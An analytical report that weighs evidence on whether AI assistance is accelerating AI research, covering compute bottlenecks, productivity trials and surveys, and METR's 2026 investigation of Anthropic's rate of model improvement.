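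| Researcher speed-up | Pace of progress, elasticity 1 | Pace of progress, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.5 |

With an elasticity of 1, researchers keep finding ways to learn more from each hour of compute when all the chips are busy, for example by testing ideas at a smaller scale or stopping a failing run early, whereas with an elasticity of 0.5 they soon run out of such methods and have to wait. The two cases give almost the same results at a speed-up of 2, so a laboratory can learn little from its early experience with AI assistants about what would happen at 10 or 100.

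### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and that most of the increase is due to AI. Since faster researchers do not increase training compute, she estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to account for the doubling. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the researcher speed-up is the square of that figure, or between four and nine times.

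That would be enough to double the pace at the start. But a laboratory that makes progress twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this increasing difficulty. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the pace at double. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up is perhaps tenfold.

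Cotra imagines every researcher working ten times faster, as if they lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would speed up research much less, because people have to divide the work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

Cotra's figure agrees well with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but METR considers those reports very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Her figure is also imprecise because squaring magnifies any error. METR thinks the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI caused all of the change and both *s* and α are 0.5, a pace of 1.3 implies a researcher speed-up of 2.6, and a pace of 3 implies 25, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.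 Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Applied to the central estimate of 1.9, that lowers the implied speed-up to about six.

Cotra also treats benchmark scores as a measure of effective compute. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement.

Despite these problems, the finding is somewhat relevant to the elasticity. If labour replaced compute as poorly as in the right-hand column of the table, AI assistance could not have sped up progress by more than a factor of 1.5. A doubling of the pace caused mostly by AI would be evidence that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips better than that column assumes. The low end of METR's range would be compatible with either column.

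If AI made researchers ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the pace of AI progress would roughly double at first. It would then drift back towards its old level because, as Cotra argues, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Only a speed-up that kept growing could sustain the higher pace, which is why forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on each generation of AI helping to build a better one.

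### How well do the assumptions hold up?

The share of progress that comes from algorithms has only a modest effect on the result. Greenblatt puts that share at two-fifths, and Cotra's figures imply between a half and two-thirds. With α at 0.5, a tenfold speed-up in research would make AI improve 1.9 times as fast if the share is two-fifths, and 2.4 times as fast if it is two-thirds.

The treatment of compute matters more. Greenblatt estimates that tenfold labour would make overall AI progress about 3.2 times as fast, after deducting a "compute bottleneck tax" from the gain in algorithmic progress. This corresponds to a tax of about 40%; the answer would be 4.6 with no tax and 2.8 with a tax of 50%. But he also calls taking the square root of the labour speed-up a reasonable starting guess, and with his two-fifths share for algorithmic progress, that gives 1.9. The two methods differ by a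 factor of 1.7 for a tenfold speed-up, but they nearly agree for a threefold one, at 1.6 and 1.3.

Kwa cites a later version of Greenblatt's view, in which research speeds up in proportion to labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Researchers would then need to work only about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of research. This figure is lower than Cotra's four to nine mostly because Kwa applies the powers to AI progress as a whole, whereas Cotra counts training compute separately as something that researchers cannot speed up. If half of progress comes from training compute, the same power of 0.55 means researchers would need to work about 7.4 times faster to double overall progress.

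Outsiders have little direct evidence on the weight of labour. In a simple competitive market, a company would divide its budget between staff and chips in proportion to their importance. Anthropic spends more on compute than on researchers, which suggests a weight below 0.5 for labour. But no company can pay its current staff to think ten times as fast, so budgets are weak evidence of what that speed would be worth.

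OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these losses are equally bad, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives labour a weight of about 0.4, or about 0.5 with a plausible allowance for crowding in large teams. Both weights are close to the one Cotra assumes.

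The same arithmetic implies that the agents make these researchers only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, far less than Anthropic's staff report. Perhaps OpenAI's agents help less, or perhaps people answering a hypothetical question about their team's budget do not answer as an economic model would predict. The survey also covers only moderate cuts from today's levels, so it provides no information about the elasticity at a speed-up of ten or a hundred. Estimating the elasticity from wages and spending on chips does not help much either, because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

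Growth in compute also speeds up research, which complicates comparisons with the past. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by his formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually without any help from AI. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling. Capabilities might not improve five times as fast, because some of the compute growth would offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

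### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to compare three companies instead of using a formula. The companies have the same total compute, equivalent to running ten million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | One week | One year | 50 years |
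| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | As at a frontier company | Everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future frontier company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers that each match the best human and run 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland think that SlowCorp would achieve very little in its week, and that NormalCorp could match it in at most a tenth of NormalCorp's own time. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They infer that AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

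This is consistent with the answer of about 2 for a tenfold speed-up, because AutomatedCorp has far more than ten times the labour. Its staff are 50 times as fast, and having 50 times as many adds perhaps another factor of three after Greenblatt and Lifland's heavy discount for crowding. Together these give about 160 times the labour. The square root of 160 is roughly 13, before any gain from the staff's higher quality. If algorithms account for half of progress, making them improve 20 times as fast would make AI as a whole improve about ten times as fast.

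The argument assumes that the two steps are symmetrical, and someone who thinks chips are the main constraint has good reason to reject that assumption. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour and compute are balanced at NormalCorp, SlowCorp would be nearly 80 times slower than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be less than twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water greatly reduces the harvest but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases it.

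They reply that AI research shows no sign of having a narrow range in which labour and compute balance. The compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. If compute and researchers had been in balance then, researchers would now be by far the scarcer input, and speeding them up would help enormously. A critic answers that the relevant measure might be the number of experiments near the frontier, which has not grown in the same way because each one now needs far more chips.

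Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly and have no researchers better than our median. If the aliens asked whether working at human speed would help them much, the argument that present conditions happen to be balanced would seem as convincing to them as it does to us. Only experiments, or a detailed understanding of how research works, could show that returns to labour fall off sharply at the human level rather than elsewhere.

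The comparison is also asymmetric because human laboratories have adapted their methods to their current ratio of staff to chips. Cutting the staff's time to a week would wreck those methods, whereas AutomatedCorp would have ample time to develop new ones. SlowCorp's poor performance may therefore make labour look more valuable than it is. If SlowCorp had always been organised around scarce labour and abundant chips, it might do considerably better than a modern company that suddenly lost most of its researchers' time.

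### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, providing 900 times the labour. In this scenario, research compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies. Each researcher estimated how much faster a past project would have gone and how long several years of normal AI progress would take.

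| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

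Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. The conversion formula gives a similar range, from 1.5 times if labour is a poor substitute for compute to about 15 times if 900 times the labour is as good as a 900-fold speed-up. It gives 3.2 times if the extra copies add nothing to the thirtyfold speed-up.

The researchers disagreed even about whether the advantage would grow or shrink over time. The fourth expected a rapid burst followed by slower gains, which would happen if the automated company soon ran out of easy improvements. The first and fifth expected the advantage to grow. One interviewee thought a change as big as the transformer was likely within three to ten years, and that abundant labour would make it happen sooner.

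Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed more about how much could be gained by managing the chips better. Estimates of the gain from running experiments without bugs ranged from 5% to a factor of five. One researcher thought that good experimenters already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, given how noisy the results are. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments even modestly better could matter a great deal.

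The sample was very small, with five people recruited through the interviewers' professional contacts, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress. They were also imagining full automation without having seen the AI systems of 2026, which were still two years away. Forethought modelled full automation separately, drawing partly on surveys of this kind and partly on a Cobb-Douglas calculation. It estimates that algorithmic progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If algorithms account for half of progress, the median estimate would make overall progress 4.5 times as fast.

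### Are chips and senior judgement the real limits?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through algorithms alone. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives an early version of the objection. Training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware, and a smarter researcher may get more out of each training run but still has to do the runs. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI development or a thousand times. The figure would be about three if each advance depends on a long series of small results that must be gathered first, but it could be a thousand if people routinely overlook breakthroughs that the existing data already support.

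Sceptics add that the chips at a frontier laboratory are already busy around the clock, so adding many AI engineers would mostly lengthen the queue to use them. More small experiments might not help either, since a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and vice versa. A successful method must then work alongside hundreds of others in a huge training system, and few people understand the whole system well enough to choose what goes in. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. If those researchers still think at human speed, AI that writes code instantly might double the pace of research but would not multiply it by ten. The companies could also have hired many more engineers by now if ordinary engineering were what held them back.

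The point about hiring is weak because companies can recruit more engineers but not ones who work ten times as fast, and speed matters when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Engineers also save compute by making code more efficient and catching errors before a run starts. Several of Forethought's interviewees said that coding time, not chips, usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them.

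The value of those small experiments is harder to estimate. Newer algorithms generally still do better than older ones when studies run them at older, smaller scales, which suggests that small tests are informative. But a laboratory that tested ideas only in small models could have rejected some important methods. One interviewee thought that training on human ratings, which works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The training behind reasoning models needs a model that sometimes reaches the right answer, since otherwise there is no success to learn from. Better judgement about the smallest scale at which a test is meaningful would reduce this problem, though the largest runs would remain expensive.

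The argument about senior judgement is a reason to doubt that coding assistants alone can produce a tenfold speed-up. Greenblatt defines a tenfold speed-up as one that is as useful as having every employee run ten times faster, including the few who choose the direction of research. If AI speeds up the engineers but not those few, the company has not achieved it. The argument doesn't change what would follow if a more capable system did produce a tenfold speed-up. The shortage of chips, by contrast, would persist even if everyone thought ten times as fast.

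In its investigation at Anthropic, METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back further progress over the following 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether the company's researchers were finding ways around the shortage of chips or had not yet run into it.

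## How much more productive are AI researchers today?

Nobody has a reliable figure. In METR's controlled trials, experienced programmers using 2025 AI tools took anywhere from about a fifth longer to about a fifth less time than without them. Anthropic's staff, using 2026 models, say they are four to twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Their tools are much better than those in the trials, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and some of what the staff now produce is work they would once have skipped.

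### Controlled trials

METR ran its first trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the design. The developers listed 246 real tasks in total, each of which would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools. The developers recorded their screens and reported their times. Because they made their estimates before they knew which tasks would allow AI, METR could use the estimates to adjust for differences in task size.

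According to eWeek's *Surprise*, the developers had expected AI to shorten the work by about 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speed-up factor of 0.84. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% more productive.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. It applies to a few experts using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well, and METR warned at the time that later models might speed up the same people. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because most evidence on newer models is people's estimates of their own productivity.

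METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the results alongside those of the first trial:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.2 |
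| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and METR does not trust either. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

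Task times were also hard to measure because developers who use AI agents often work on something else while an agent runs. Some could not say how long the first task had taken them.

Randomising people instead of tasks would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder, since half the developers would have to work without AI throughout. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. These trials become more expensive as AI improves, because someone still has to do the comparison tasks without it. If AI makes a task ten times as fast, doing it without AI takes ten times as many paid hours.

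METR's fixed-task pilot, in which Fable 5 gave a speed-up of 1.8 over Opus 4.6, avoids much of this because participants could not choose their task and nobody had to work without AI. But the task was to make a training script run faster, which suits AI unusually well because the running time shows immediately whether a change has worked. The result may not carry over to research where it takes weeks to find out whether an idea was good.

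### Records of developers' output

Observational studies use records of ordinary work, so nobody has to work without AI. He et al. (2026) found that 802 developers wrote pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at about 2.1 times the baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Such studies can cover far more people than a trial, but they make it harder to separate the effect of AI from the effect of whatever led people to adopt it. For example, developers may adopt an AI agent just as they start a busy project, when their output would have risen anyway.

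The gap between coding and releases suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users, or that something other than coding, such as design, testing or review, limits how often a team can finish a product. Releases measure finished work better than counts of code changes do, though releases also vary in size and usefulness. In AI research, the equivalent of a release might be an improvement that makes it into the next model, which neither study measures.

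### What people report

The earliest estimates from inside the frontier companies were low. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Lifland and his colleagues asked a handful of current and former researchers there by what factor AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. Four answers fell between about 1.05 and 1.3, and one was 2. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researcher speed, as in Cotra's calculation, an answer of 1.2 implies that researchers work about 1.4 times as fast. Lifland suspected that at least two respondents had not distinguished between algorithmic progress and personal productivity.

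Later surveys asked people about their own work. Several come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong discusses the figures for Opus 4.5, including doubts that such self-reports are accurate.

| Date | Respondents | What the survey asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024–March 2025 | Current and former frontier researchers | "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" | 1.05 to 1.3, with one answer of 2 |
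| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, all heavy users of Opus 4.5 | Gain in own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff using Opus 4.6 | Gain in own productivity | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | How long their tasks would have taken without AI | Median 3 |
| February–April 2026 | The same 349 | How much more value they produce with AI | Medians from 1.4 to 2 |
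| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff using Mythos Preview | Output compared with having no AI models, on projects they would have worked on regardless | Median about 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff using its best internal model | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12 on average |

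METR's survey of 349 technical workers shows how much the wording can matter. METR asked about the gain in value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have delivered without AI

Answers to the first and third questions differed meaningfully, so respondents were evidently unsure about their own figures. The two should agree, since someone who would need two months to match last month's work would presumably have delivered half as much value in one. METR had also expected the number of copies to be clearly larger than the number of months, because people who divide up a job lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this.

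METR looked closely at seven people who had given an answer of ten or more to at least two of these questions. It could examine public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew about AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

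The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other participants came from its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it.

### Anthropic's fourfold and twelvefold figures

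In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview plausible but expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The survey covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which helps because it should exclude most of the work they took on only because AI made it easy.

Greenblatt was unconvinced. He read the claim as possibly meaning that Anthropic would be as happy as it is with AI if it had no AI but its employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He tentatively guessed that this kind of speed-up was about 1.55x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asks Anthropic to publish its leaders' estimates of a clearly defined quantity and suggests that an outside body conduct the surveys. If Anthropic thinks the poll mostly captures people's general impressions,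 he wants it to say so.

Greenblatt may have been too sceptical, though. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

Anthropic does not seem to have taken its staff's figure literally either. It said at the time that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. If labour and compute have equal weights and half of progress comes from algorithms, a true ninefold speed-up would be enough to double the pace. By October, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, while staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, well below fortyfold.

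The Indian Express describes the twelvefold figure as a gain in productivity, while Infobae describes it as a gain in speed. That difference mattered a great deal in METR's survey of technical workers. METR distrusts the polls behind the twelvefold figure because staff answered them with little effort on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and because a gain for individuals does not mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

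METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, saying it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

### How much of the code does AI write?

Chan and colleagues cite a report by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. In October 2024, Google's chief executive had put the share at just over a quarter. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

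The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much productivity has changed. If AI writes 80% of the code and people still write as much as before, the total amount of code has grown fivefold. If the total has not changed, AI is only writing code that people would otherwise have written, and engineers may spend the time they save explaining what they want and correcting the result. AI could also save a researcher weeks by spotting a flaw in an experiment, without writing any code.

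Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is more informative because it measures a change in the total. But the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Every economic model Kwa tried gives a researcher speed-up of more than 2x, but he assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true speed-up is lower.

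### Why do the methods disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from tasks that people take on only because AI has made them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI does not speed up the other 36 hours of work. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours by hand, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times. But if the website adds little to the research, the gain in value is close to zero.

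In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it presumably had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of output would therefore exaggerate their value, but leaving them out would miss a real benefit.

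Trials, by contrast, exclude many tasks that are worth doing only with AI, because participants choose tasks they would be willing to do by hand. This may explain why METR found so little improvement in late 2025, when many developers were already refusing to work without AI.

People can easily forget the time they spend checking AI's work when they estimate how much time it has saved them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. It now has Claude check every proposed change before merging. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Someone who has just received a better model may also notice the tasks it has sped up before noticing how much time the others take.

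Another part of the gap probably arises because people misjudge their own speed. In METR's first trial, the developers' perceived speed-up was about one and a half times the measured one. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by a similar proportion in March 2026, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7, close to the 2.8 that Kwa derives from code output in the following quarter. The same correction would reduce 12 to about eight. The correction is only a rough guide, since these are different people using different tools, but it suggests that self-reports can be substantially inflated and still reflect a large gain.

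The age of the models also matters. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own, date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Its 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that measured both the actual and the perceived gain for the same people. Participants in its 2026 survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The rise in Anthropic's polls is steeper. That rise is easier to believe than the level of any single poll, because exaggeration alone could explain it only if staff exaggerated far more in October than in March. The size of the increase is uncertain, however, because the wording and the respondents changed between polls.

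Some of the apparent disagreement arises because some estimates describe individual researchers and others describe the whole company. In February 2026, when the median Anthropic respondent reported a doubling of productivity, Amodei said that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. These figures are consistent because, on common assumptions, researchers who work twice as fast make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

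For Anthropic in late 2026, a researcher speed-up of 3 to 8 times seems more plausible than 1.2 or 12 times. The lower end is close to Kwa's estimate for the second quarter, when the company's models were weaker. The upper end is the self-reported twelvefold speed-up after correcting for misjudgement. If 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, METR's central estimate of the pace of progress implies a speed-up of about 6 times. None of these estimates is strong by itself, and the last depends on an uncertain conversion between researcher speed and progress. Other companies may have gained less, and OpenAI's trade-off survey implies a speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.7 times.

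### Better measurements

Forecasters already rely on these weak figures. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use reported gains among AI engineers to estimate that, since the launch of coding agents, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9%. A ten-point gain would then multiply productivity by about 2.4. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If the engineers overstated their gains, the 9% is too high.

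Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics that companies and outside organisations could track. Several would address the faults described above:

| Metric | Which fault it would help with |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems on research tasks | The tasks are fixed, and companies can quickly repeat the tests on new models |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Measured results replace people's impressions of themselves |
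| Staff surveys | They are cheap enough to keep up with new models, and can compare safety teams with others |
| Records of how researchers spend their time, perhaps from tracking software | They show how much time goes on instructing AI and reviewing its work |
| Retrospective checks for errors that escaped review | They show whether the extra output is sound |
| Researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of spending that goes on capital | They show how the whole company has changed, not just what individuals report |

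Time records would probably be the most cost-effective addition. If researchers used to spend half their week writing code and now spend a tenth of it directing and checking agents, an analyst can estimate the speed-up without asking them to imagine a world without AI. Company-wide figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a company might slow its hiring or buy more chips for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. They also propose tracking how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and what they permit AI systems to do, though these measure autonomy and oversight more than productivity.

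No single metric in the table would show whether the additional work was worth doing. METR tries to measure this with its questions about value, and recommends putting them to managers or in-house productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than people judging themselves. It also suggests asking participants how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking away some participants' access so that the choice is real. In its 2026 survey the choice was hypothetical, and the median respondent claimed they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be closer to what forecasters want to know than any count of code.

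Anthropic already has much of this information. Mowshowitz lists what METR's investigators could see there, including surveys by team, code and pull-request counts, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records attributing progress to particular staff. Companies consider such data commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of it and publish only industry-wide totals.

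## Is AI progress already speeding up because of AI?

AI is probably already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the difference. The evidence for the speedup is fairly good, though estimates from different analyses range from 1.1 to nearly 3 times the earlier pace. The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker, and Anthropic has kept most of it confidential. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

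### METR's investigation

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount and training compute. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and historical data on algorithmic efficiency.

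According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the benchmark scores are Anthropic's own. Anthropic also withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

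METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals and say whether a finding depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and other material from METR's roughly 100-page report.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

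### How much faster?

Overall, METR judges that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project agree with this judgement. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work.

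The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, AECI, have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as in the previous two years, as quoted by Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

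Anthropic had already published lower figures. Mowshowitz reports that the company's September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
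| METR's analysis of the index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the pooled figure could be the misleading one. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

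### Measuring a change of slope

To look for an acceleration, analysts plot each model's score against its date and fit a line that can bend. If the score rises by *b* points a year before the bend and *c* points a year after it, progress has become *c*/*b* times as fast. LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and reported a later slope of 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 implies that the earlier slope was about 15 points a year.

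The newest models have a large influence on the later slope. Suppose an analyst fixes the bend at October 2025 and fits the later line through that point using least squares, the usual method. The slope is then an average of the growth rates implied by each model since the bend, weighted by the square of the elapsed time. A model released 12 months after the bend therefore counts four times as much as one released after six.

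In an invented example, progress is 15 points a year before the bend. Three public models appear three, six and nine months after it, and all three fit a rate of 25 points a year, so progress seems to be 1.7 times as fast as before. The company then reveals two unreleased models, at 11 and 12 months, that fit a rate of 31 points a year from the bend. Adding them raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

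METR's real estimate rose by the same amount for the same reason. It was higher than the figure for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dates an unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

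METR had good reason to include these models, since they are the best evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving now. But nobody outside the company can test them, and errors in only one or two of their scores could noticeably change the result. The 95% interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include.

The scale of the index is another source of uncertainty. Suppose that successive models solve 60, 80 and then 90 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. The second step looks half as large as the first, but it could represent a bigger gain in ability if the last tasks are far harder than the others. Analysts must assume a distribution of difficulty to convert such results into points. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

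This problem grows as models approach perfect scores, when a few hard tasks determine most of the remaining differences. Models are getting closer to that point on Anthropic's benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 would barely be an acceleration, so the index alone cannot establish that the pace has doubled. METR's judgement also depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### A jump or a lasting change?

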